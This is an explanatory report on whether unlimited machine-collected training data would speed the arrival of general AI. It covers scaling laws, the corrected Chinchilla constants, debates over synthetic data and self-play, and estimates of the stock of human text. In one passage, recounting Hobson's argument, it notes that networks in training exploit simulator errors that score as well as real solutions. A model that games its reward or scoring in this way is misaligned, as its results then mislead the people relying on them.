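# Would an unlimited supply of automatically collected training data bring general AI sooner?

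## The question and the argument for a shorter path

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from human-written text. The supply is finite, and developers already train their best models on much of the good text. If machines could collect or generate unlimited new training data, this limit would disappear. Some researchers expect that general AI (roughly, AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people) would then arrive sooner. Whether it would, and by how much, depends on how models turn data into skill and on what data the machines can supply.

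### How a language model learns

A model processes text as tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word, and it is trained by repeatedly predicting the next token. For example, given the first four words of "The kettle began to whistle", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.25 to "boil" and 0.05 to "whistle". The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word, "whistle", so here it is about 3.0. If that probability had been 0.5, the error would have been about 0.7. The model's loss is the average of this error over text outside its training data, and lower is better. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers whose count measures its size, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable.

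Nobody had to label the kettle sentence, because the next word was already in the text and served as the answer. Researchers therefore call the method self-supervised training. It removes the cost of labelling but still requires new material. Once a model has trained on the kettle sentence many times, it predicts "whistle" with near certainty, and another pass teaches it almost nothing.

Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a standard dense model with N parameters and D training tokens, C ≈ 6ND. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the corrections. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² operations. Doubling the tokens doubles the training compute for a given model, so even free data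 are useful only to a developer who can pay to process them.

### What machines can collect

Data count as automatically collected when machines gather or generate them without a person writing or labelling each item for training. Web crawlers, for example, are programs that copy public pages. Companies record how people use their products, including their conversations with chatbots. Cameras and other sensors capture video and the movements of cars and robots. Models generate synthetic text for other models to train on. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks that a program can score, such as a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, and learns from its own attempts.

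Data can be collected automatically and still be limited in supply. A crawler runs without human help but can copy only what people have already published. Records of product use grow with the number of users, and video grows with the number of cameras and the hours they run. But a developer can produce more synthetic text and scored attempts just by buying more computing time, so the claim of an unlimited supply depends mostly on those two.

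### Two dates of arrival

General AI has several definitions, and the value of extra data depends on which one is used. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses the common one, human-level performance on a wide range of tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Forethought treats the automation of most real-world work as a later stage with its own data needs. That makes sense, because an AI company can't observe work in a hospital or a shipyard as easily as it can observe its own AI research.

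However general AI is defined, the time saved is the difference between when it would arrive on a data-limited path, where compute keeps growing but the supply of new useful data does not, and when it would arrive with an unlimited supply. A forecast that general AI is near does not measure this difference. The unlimited supply would save no time if better algorithms would let a data-limited developer build general AI in the same year. If the data-limited path would never lead to general AI, the time saved cannot be expressed as a number of years.

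Nobody can observe AI progress both with and without an unlimited supply of automatically collected data. Forethought judges that the shortage of good web text slowed progress in 2025, while new techniques such as RL kept the overall pace up. RL is itself an automatic source of data, so 2025 is not a clean example of either path.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for a shorter path has six premises and a conclusion.

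1. Capability follows loss: a model that predicts unseen text better is also better at useful tasks.
2. Loss falls as a model trains on more data.
3. Human text is finite, and training will use up the good part of it.
4. Automatic sources have no such limit.
5. Data from those sources are useful enough to stand in for human text.
6. Developers have, or will have, the compute to process them.
7. So general AI arrives sooner than on the data-limited path.

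All six premises are at least partly empirical, but some are more settled than others. Researchers have measured how loss falls as data increases across many training runs and fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the results. Predictions far beyond the measured range are extrapolations. Human text is clearly finite, but estimating when it will run short requires evidence. Lower loss is only loosely linked to greater capability in ordinary training, and the link may not matter at all for RL, because a model that practises scored tasks gets better at them directly, whether or not it also gets better at predicting human text.

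Whether automatic sources are unlimited depends partly on the definition. A program can print text forever, but the empirical question is whether its output keeps containing anything to learn. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this question precise. Suppose an observer tries to predict the items a system produces, and let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error on item T after studying the first t items. The output is novel if, wherever the observer stops studying, there is always some later item with a higher expected error. It is learnable if studying more items always lowers the expected error on those still to come. An observer can't keep learning from a television that shows noise, even if it runs forever. With one kind of random noise, the output is novel only until the observer has learned the noise's statistics. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds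 of noise, the output stays novel, but studying past noise no longer helps the observer predict what comes next.

Real training systems have the same problem. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Novelty in its behaviour began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks were all variants of a game and not rich enough, and because its neural network was too small.

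To assess the premise that the new data are useful enough, Forethought distinguishes quantity from quality and coverage. More data of a kind the developer already has add quantity, better demonstrations of the same skills add quality, and data on skills absent from the collection add coverage. Even an unlimited source may add no coverage. The relative token value, q, summarizes much of this. It is the training value of one token from a new source relative to one token of good human text. At q = 0.1, a developer needs ten new tokens to replace one token of human text, and ten times the compute to process them at a given model size.

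Even if every premise is true, the conclusion follows only if a lack of data is what holds progress back. If compute or ideas are scarcer than data, more data would do little to bring general AI sooner.

### Who has argued for it

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argued that the hard part of machine learning had moved from how to train a model to what to train it on. Any fixed dataset, they wrote, leaves things out and becomes outdated, and so does a fixed simulator, however many settings it offers. They proposed two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model trains on the data at hand. In the outer loop, the system searches for data on which the current model does badly but could improve, whether by crawling the web, recording the model's work with users, asking human experts or generating examples. Their running example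 is a virtual assistant that browses the web for its user. If it keeps failing on some kind of website, the outer loop gathers or simulates more such sites. The model would then learn from "an unlimited stream of data at the frontier of its capabilities".

The same paper gives a good example of how this could fail. Suppose the assistant finds bargains on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, so more of its new training data come from Amazon pages and it gets even better at using Amazon, until it never looks at another shop. It then stops learning, even though data keep arriving. The paper also calls for grounding, which means that the tasks should resemble ones people care about, because skill at the game Minecraft is no reason to trust a system to drive a car. Its claim is more about how much a system can eventually learn than how fast. A system that explores well should eventually overtake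 one that explores less, but Jiang and colleagues don't say when. They also define general intelligence in relative terms, so that one model is more general than another if it meets the standard on more tasks and does no worse on the rest. This definition has no end point for which a date could be given.

Jiang presented the idea to a wider audience in 2023 in *Software²*, published in The Gradient. *Software²* states the promise more plainly, as software that produces its own "potentially unlimited" training tasks and data. Jiang also linked the idea to data scarcity, citing projections that training sets might outgrow the supply of good web text as soon as 2025.

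David Silver, a key developer of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a bolder version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They wrote that most of the human data that could still improve a strong model had already been used for training or soon would be. They argued that its replacement must improve as the model improves, which rules out any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data. They proposed using experience, which is data that an agent generates by acting in an environment and observing the results. In their view, experience meets the condition because a stronger agent reaches situations that it could not have reached before.

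Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with the proof checker, which expanded the data a thousandfold without anyone writing the new proofs. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is about the most favourable case imaginable, because the checker is fast, cheap to run and very unlikely to accept a false proof.

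Outside mathematics, Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from measurable consequences such as exam results, heart rates or carbon dioxide levels. Such signals are plentiful, but agents must wait for real events, such as drug trials, to produce them. Silver and Sutton describe this delay as a possible "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. Even an unlimited source can yield only a limited amount of data each year, and that yearly amount is what matters for how soon general AI could arrive.

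The people who expect an unlimited supply also disagree about where it will come from. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that any program that generates it is tiny compared with the world it imitates. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, added that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data is good. If Javed is right, producing good synthetic text is less automatic than it looks.

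A more modest form of the argument doesn't require an unlimited supply of data. *Are LLMs running out of data?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that supply is elastic, because plenty of data surely remain outside the top models and somebody will bring them to market for some price. On this view, developers face a rising cost rather than a fixed limit, and how much time they save depends on how steeply that cost rises.

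### Hobson's data-limited future and Zoellner's reply

Donald Hobson (2022) described the opposite expectation in *A Data limited future*, posted that August on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. He assumed that scaling trends would roughly continue and that deep learning can do anything with enough data, but that the data would be hard to get. In his scenario, language models improve only modestly because they already use most of the good text. Self-driving cars arrive after developers have run a great many simulations and let a thousand cars crash around a purpose-built town in the desert. Robots learn to make omelettes if someone provides eggs in bulk and a team to clean up the first attempts.

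In that world, AI masters any task that many people do every day and machines can record, along with any task it can attempt blindly a million times. It does not master invention, because there are too few examples of people making breakthroughs in AI research for a model to learn the skill by imitation, and a model trained on existing code writes code much like it. People keep one advantage, the ability to learn from little data. Hobson thought this situation could plausibly last more than a decade, until someone found a far more data-efficient algorithm or got a language model to write the code for one.

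Logan Zoellner answered in the comments with five points. People learn from much less data than Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model. Developers had barely begun to use media other than text, and YouTube alone was more than a hundred times bigger. Self-play, in which a system competes against itself, gives "literally limitless amounts of data". Regularization, a set of techniques that keep a model from merely memorising its training set, makes data limits less important. Where data had already run out, models were still weakly superhuman.

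Only the points about video and self-play support the idea of an unlimited supply. The others are reasons to think that a shortage would not hurt much, and if they are right, an unlimited supply saves less time. The most striking of these is the comparison with people. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the language a person takes in from birth to adulthood at about 200 million tokens, against tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model. Human brains prove that a better algorithm exists, but they don't bring anyone closer to finding it. Hobson accepted that learning from so little is possible, but replied that people and current networks run algorithms different enough that the scaling curves of one do not apply to the other.

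The two men agreed that self-play works for games but disagreed about whether it works elsewhere. A program that plays Go gets a clear signal of success because the rules determine who won. *The Data Wall is Important*, a forum post from the period of GPT-4, explains that a text predictor has no such signal. The predictor is scored on how well it matches what a person wrote, so text it generates itself gives it nothing independent to check against, and any odd habit in that text grows stronger with each round of training. Zoellner answered that physics, software and fusion reactors can all be simulated, and that a simulator can provide a score.

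Hobson objects that engineers and neural networks use simulations differently. An engineer stays in the region where the simulation is accurate and corrects it when it drifts. A neural network in training moves into regions where the simulation is wrong, because a design that exploits an error scores as well as one that works. The simulator would therefore have to cover everything an engineer might try, match reality closely, and use little enough compute to run millions of blind trials. New physics is harder still, because someone has to work out how to simulate a theory before anyone can do it, and even a proton would be hard to recognise in the output. In AI research, each serious trial takes a lot of compute, and a collection of special-purpose tricks can win any particular benchmark.

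Zoellner then asked whether an AI that could get full marks on every Putnam exam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, would not also be superhuman at the Yang–Mills mass gap, part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Hobson conceded that formal proof suits self-play. But he doubted that an AI could learn to translate loosely worded human mathematics into formal statements, because twenty years of Putnam papers contain only 240 problems. He was also not sure that the Putnam system would work at all.

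Hobson's long plateau has not appeared in mathematics. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's program AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 exam in the proof language Lean, eight of them within the exam time. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) describes a much larger result, in which about 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, sometimes break down. Hobson's remark that a reinforcement learner writing code would produce nothing nontrivial that compiles has also proved wrong, at least for models that first train on human code. In 2025 Silver and Sutton observed that coding systems were learning increasingly from running their programs and seeing what happened. But a computer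 can check proofs and programs, and Hobson himself had marked formal proof as open to self-play. These successes are much weaker evidence about fusion reactors. They also don't show how much of the gain came from additional data and how much from compute or better methods.

Those on Hobson's side of the argument have since focused on tasks that no program can score. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) contends that the relevant data do not exist for most work. The web holds plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company but almost no step-by-step records of anyone doing it, so training on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the exception because the text is the work itself. Reed argues that simulation cannot fill the gap, because success depends on what customers or voters want and nobody knows that until they choose. In Reed's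 view, the data will come only from using AI across the economy, which will be slow and expensive. Silver and Sutton similarly want agents to learn from the real world and acknowledge that this takes time.

Forethought is more optimistic about the pace. It estimates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per occupation. Forethought considers the bigger uncertainty to be whether companies would share such recordings. But the estimate also assumes a future learning algorithm that needs no more experience than a person does, and a developer with that algorithm would have much less use for an unlimited supply of data.

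## How loss falls when new data never run out

Of the six premises, the one that researchers have measured best is that loss falls as a model trains on more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the scaling law that most later work uses. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the DeepMind model they trained to test their findings:

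L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants fitted to measured losses. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know from "The kettle began to" whether the writer went on to "whistle" or "boil". A/N^α is the penalty for the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on finitely many tokens. These two penalties make up the excess loss, and both shrink as power laws. With α = 0.348, doubling the parameters multiplies the size penalty by about 0.79 at any starting size. More data can reduce only B/D^β, so the loss of a model of fixed size levels off at E + A/N^α even if its data never run out.

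### Kaplan, Chinchilla and a correction

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found that loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute (C). They concluded that developers should spend most of a growing budget on bigger models. In their fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27, so a developer with a thousand times more compute needs about 6.5 times more tokens. If they had been right, a shortage of text would have been a distant problem. The large models that followed fit this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

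Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that model size and tokens should grow equally, each roughly as the square root of compute. A thousand times more compute then calls for about 32 times more tokens. They attributed much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each batch adjusts the parameters and usually falls towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every run. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point, which distorted their comparison of short and long training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites later work that found further causes, including how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, and confirms that the Chinchilla guidance is robust.

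Chinchilla, the model trained to test this, used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

The advice was sound, but the published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a figure, then refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original team's fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as that team confirmed.

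| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues (unrounded) | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Optimal tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The error mattered because the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter (last row), while Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, a figure their two other methods supported. The corrected constants agree with those methods but are still uncertain enough to allow anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10²⁶ operations or more.

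### The best split of a compute budget

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute C and as much fresh text as it wants. Because C = 6ND, choosing the model size also fixes the number of tokens, D = C/(6N). The excess loss then depends on N alone:

A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

A bigger model reduces the first term, but it leaves compute for fewer tokens and so increases the second. The sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

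αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, a 1% increase in parameters and a 1% increase in tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. Combining the condition with D = C/(6N) gives the compute-optimal split:

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the replication's constants, the exponents are 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for tokens, so both grow roughly as the square root of compute. Putting N and D back into the formula shows that the two penalties fall at the same rate:

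excess loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) ≈ C^(−0.18)

The original constants give an exponent of about −0.155, so the correction makes additional compute look somewhat more productive.

With C = 6 × 10²³ operations, close to Chinchilla's budget, the best model under the corrected formula has 74 billion parameters and trains on 1.36 trillion tokens. Its predicted excess loss is 0.156 and its predicted total loss is 1.973. With ten times more compute, the best model has 240 billion parameters and trains on 4.2 trillion tokens, and the predicted losses fall to 0.104 and 1.921. The added compute therefore removes a third of the excess loss but less than 3% of the total. Halving the excess loss takes about 49 times more compute and nearly seven times more tokens.

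### Why compute sets the pace

The compute-optimal curve already assumes an unlimited supply of data. Hoffmann and colleagues never trained a model on more tokens than their dataset contained, and they said their experiments were in the "infinite data regime". A developer with endless new text of the same quality can therefore stay on the curve, but cannot reach a lower loss than it predicts for a given amount of compute. How fast the developer's loss falls depends on how fast its compute grows.

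Training on more data without more compute can even raise the loss. If the developer in the example spent the same 6 × 10²³ operations on ten times as many tokens, its model could have only 7.4 billion parameters, and the excess loss would rise from 0.156 to 0.211.

An unlimited supply of data becomes valuable when compute grows and the stock of data does not. The table applies the corrected formula to two developers who start from the same point. One always has enough new text, while the other is limited to its initial 1.36 trillion tokens, each used once.

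| Compute relative to the start | Tokens in the best split | Excess loss, unlimited data | Excess loss, fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 trillion | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 4.2 trillion | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 12.8 trillion | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 39 trillion | 0.046 | 0.083 |

At first the shortage raises loss only slightly, because a bigger model makes up for most of the missing text. With a thousand times more compute, however, the developer with fixed data only matches the loss that the developer with unlimited data would reach with 34 times more. Its excess loss can never fall below 0.076, the data penalty for 1.36 trillion tokens.

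These figures are extrapolations, since the fit is based on runs that used far less compute than even the first row. The last column also leaves out two effects. The developer could train on the same text several times, which would help, but a very large model might overfit, memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting anything else. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that the Chinchilla formula covers neither case because it does not distinguish the tokens a model has seen from the unique tokens available.

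Loss also depends on the quality of the new data. When the derivation includes the relative token value, q, a developer who trains only on the new source gets the loss that good human text would give with compute qC. A source with q above 1 would lower the loss at a given compute, but the gain would come from the quality of the data rather than the unlimited supply.

Some developers want more than 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users will often train a smaller model on far more tokens, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. An unlimited supply of data would help such a company serve its models more cheaply, even if it did not make its best model better.

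### Was data the active constraint in 2022?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued in the 2022 essay *chinchilla's wild implications* that language models were limited by data, not model size. Besiroglu and colleagues list the essay among works that relied on the faulty constants, so its central claim needs recalculating.

With the rounded constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, Gopher's excess loss is the sum of a 0.052 penalty for limited model size and a 0.251 penalty for limited data. Gopher could therefore have improved far more with extra data than with extra parameters. On those constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have done slightly worse than Chinchilla.

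The corrected constants still support the claim about Gopher, but less strongly. Its data penalty drops to 0.132, which is still more than twice its size penalty of 0.050. The correction matters more for Chinchilla. Under the old constants, its data penalty was about twice its size penalty (0.163 against 0.083), but under the new ones the two are nearly equal (0.075 and 0.081). Unlimited data could therefore lower Chinchilla's loss by at most 0.075, less than half of what the old constants implied.

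Models like Gopher were held back by too little training data because developers had used too much of their compute on parameters. More text was available, since Chinchilla's extra tokens came from the same collection that DeepMind had used for Gopher. Once a developer balances model size and data, neither is the main constraint, and a shortage of text matters only when that balance requires more text than the developer can get.

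The result about the infinitely large model also reverses with the corrected constants. A model with about 2.2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla using only Gopher's 300 billion tokens, at nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. This estimate is not very reliable, because the formula fits worst when a model has very few tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses. The hypothetical model would have only 0.14 tokens per parameter.

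### Newer fits and the origin of the exponents

Predictions along a fixed training recipe have worked well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Predictions for unusual combinations of size and data are less reliable. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show that the Chinchilla formula errs most where a model has very many or very few tokens for its size. The formula simply adds the two penalties, as if the benefit of more data did not depend on model size. In the measured runs, increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. Videau and colleagues therefore raise the sum of the penalties to a fitted power k:

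L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

They tested this on two sets of runs. On their own set, they held back three runs of about 10²² operations, larger than any used in the fit. The Chinchilla formula's predictions for those losses were off by 5.2% on average, and the new formula's by 0.7%. That is a large improvement, given that ten times more compute lowered the total loss by less than 3% in the example above. On the other set, Farseer, the two formulas were almost equally accurate for the largest runs, with errors of 2.5% and 2.3%. At the scale of leading models, the formulas' optimal token-to-parameter ratios differ by a factor of 100, so 20 tokens per parameter is not a firm estimate of what future models will need. The role of compute does not change, because excess loss along the optimal curve is a power law in compute under both formulas.

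Whether a new kind of data could make loss fall faster depends on where the exponents come from, and theorists disagree about that. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trace the data exponent to the text itself. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much each additional token of context reduces uncertainty about the next one. They predict the exponent from these two measurements alone, and the prediction closely matches the losses of models they trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also derives the scaling law from properties of text, in this case how its vocabulary and information grow with its length. If these theories are right, a source with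 different statistics would have its own exponent, and loss could fall faster or slower on it.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponents come from how current networks learn. They derive an exponent of 1/3 for both data and model size, which implies 1/6 (about 0.17) for compute, close to the replication's 0.18. In their account, the corrections to a model shrink as its predictions become more confident, so each training step achieves less than the one before. Tokens matter mainly because every step in single-pass training uses new ones. Once a dataset is large and varied enough, more steps on the same text might work as well as steps on new text, and an unlimited supply of new data would then be much less useful. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs further testing. Their formula fits the Chinchilla and Farseer losses well, but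 so do formulas with slightly different exponents.

Better network designs can lower the loss curve without new data. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, added layers to a model partway through training and found that this changed the exponent relating loss to compute. A standard model needed 1.55 times more compute to reach the same loss at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 times more at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7 times more at 10²⁵. The projection extends almost four orders of magnitude beyond these measurements, but more text of the same quality could not provide even the kind of gain already measured.

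### From loss to capability

All these results concern loss, but the argument that unlimited data would bring general AI sooner depends on capability. For individual tasks, the link between the two is unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a study by Lourie and colleagues in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. It also cites a more encouraging result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss tracks capability across changes in scale and network design as long as the training data stay the same. This condition weakens the case for automatically collected data, because a developer who switches to it from human text changes the training data.

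*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that the connection can hold after such a switch. It compares several strategies for expanding a limited dataset, and the benchmark results for all of them fall on a single curve when plotted against loss on held-out text. But the models were small enough that they scored close to chance on harder tests of mathematics and programming, so for those tests the comparison uses how well the model predicts the text of the correct answer, which is itself a kind of loss.

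Even with the same data, a lower loss does not guarantee a better final model. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examines models that were trained further on reasoning tasks. Those with lower loss beforehand usually did better afterwards, but in three of the five groups some did worse.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), still considers loss the best single guide to progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that training better predictors is the main source of AI's advances and that other methods mostly make use of the intelligence this produces. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the company's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI measures these losses on its own private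 code, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's, but they show that a modest-looking fall in loss can accompany a very large gain in ability.

Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and later co-founded Anthropic, replied with a counterexample. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan's figures show that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. The difference came from training after the text-prediction stage, when o1 was trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems.

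Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the industry's best score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the change, but if it did, one automatic source of data has already sped up progress in a way that the Chinchilla formula cannot capture.

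## How much human text exists and when training would use it up

Under the Chinchilla formula, a developer with a hundred times more compute needs about ten times more text. Whether it can find that much depends on how much people have written, how much of that is worth training on, and how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected a single training run to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

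### From web pages to usable tokens

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues started with the pages that Google has indexed. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. They then compared those counts with how often the words appear in RefinedWeb, a large sample of cleaned web text. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. That was their median estimate, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method is crude, since Google's interface for programmers, which they used, reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page for the same words.

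An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. The raw stock is therefore roughly:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

When Villalobos and colleagues repeatedly drew each of these numbers at random from its plausible range, the median result was slightly higher, at 510 trillion tokens. As a check, they also estimated how much text internet users have uploaded. They put the 2024 figure at between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens, scaled it by the number of people online in each earlier year, and added up the years. The total includes text on closed platforms that search engines cannot reach, so it is an upper bound.

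| Source (before any filtering) | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, as equivalent text | 300 | none given |
| Video, as equivalent text | 1,350 | none given |

Most web text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much harm to the model. In one experiment behind this range, researchers used ordinary filters to cut a Common Crawl sample to a fifth of its size, then got the best results by discarding half of what remained. Adding the discarded half back seemed no better than repeating the half they kept. A middle value of 20% leaves about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, good text.

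The last adjustment is for repetition. Training experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that repeated passes can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of that range to 5, because reaching 15 would take a very large number of inefficient passes. Multiplying 100 trillion by 3 to 5 gives 300 trillion to 500 trillion, in line with the published estimate. So only about a third or less of the 300 trillion tokens are distinct text, and the rest are repeats.

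The estimate leaves out private text. Closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training on all of it would delay using up the supply by only about a year and a half. They also doubted that developers could use it, because doing so would violate the writers' privacy, much of the text is of poor quality, and it belongs to several competing companies.

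Developers could also pay people to write more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, or nearly 90 trillion tokens. That is almost as much as all the distinct good text on the indexed web, but the wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. The argument on Marginal Revolution that somebody will supply more data at some price therefore holds for human text, but the price rises very steeply.

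### How fast the demand grows

Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimates that training compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year between 2010 and May 2024. For the leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI now estimates a factor of about 5 a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. If developers divide compute optimally between model size and training data, their datasets grow with the square root of compute, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.2 a year.

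Actual datasets have grown a little faster. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 and found that datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. They combined two projections with equal weight. One continues this trend. The other starts from a forecast of compute that accounts for limits on spending and hardware, and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. The two projections stay close until about 2030, when the one based on compute begins to slow.

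A short calculation comes close to their result. The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. Growing 2.4 times a year, they would reach 400 trillion, roughly the stock that the paper projects for the point of full use, in a little over four years. The median date in the full model is 2028. The compute for such a run follows from C = 6ND with N = D/20:

C = 0.3 × D² = 0.3 × (4 × 10¹⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ operations

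Because demand grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated stock of text changes the date of full use only slightly. Twice as much good text would delay full use by nine or ten months, and ten times as much would delay it by about two and a half years. The effect on compute is much larger, since ten times as much text is enough for a compute-optimal training run that uses a hundred times as much compute.

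The growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI also publishes a steeper trend for language datasets, 3.7 times a year. The largest training set in its list that is clearly in line with the others is the 36 trillion tokens of Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025. Starting from that size, training sets would reach 400 trillion tokens by early 2027 at 3.7 times a year, or around the start of 2028 at 2.4 times a year. The slower rate looks more plausible for the next few years, because with compute growing fivefold a year, datasets can keep growing 3.7 times a year only if developers train on ever more tokens per parameter.

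### Overtraining

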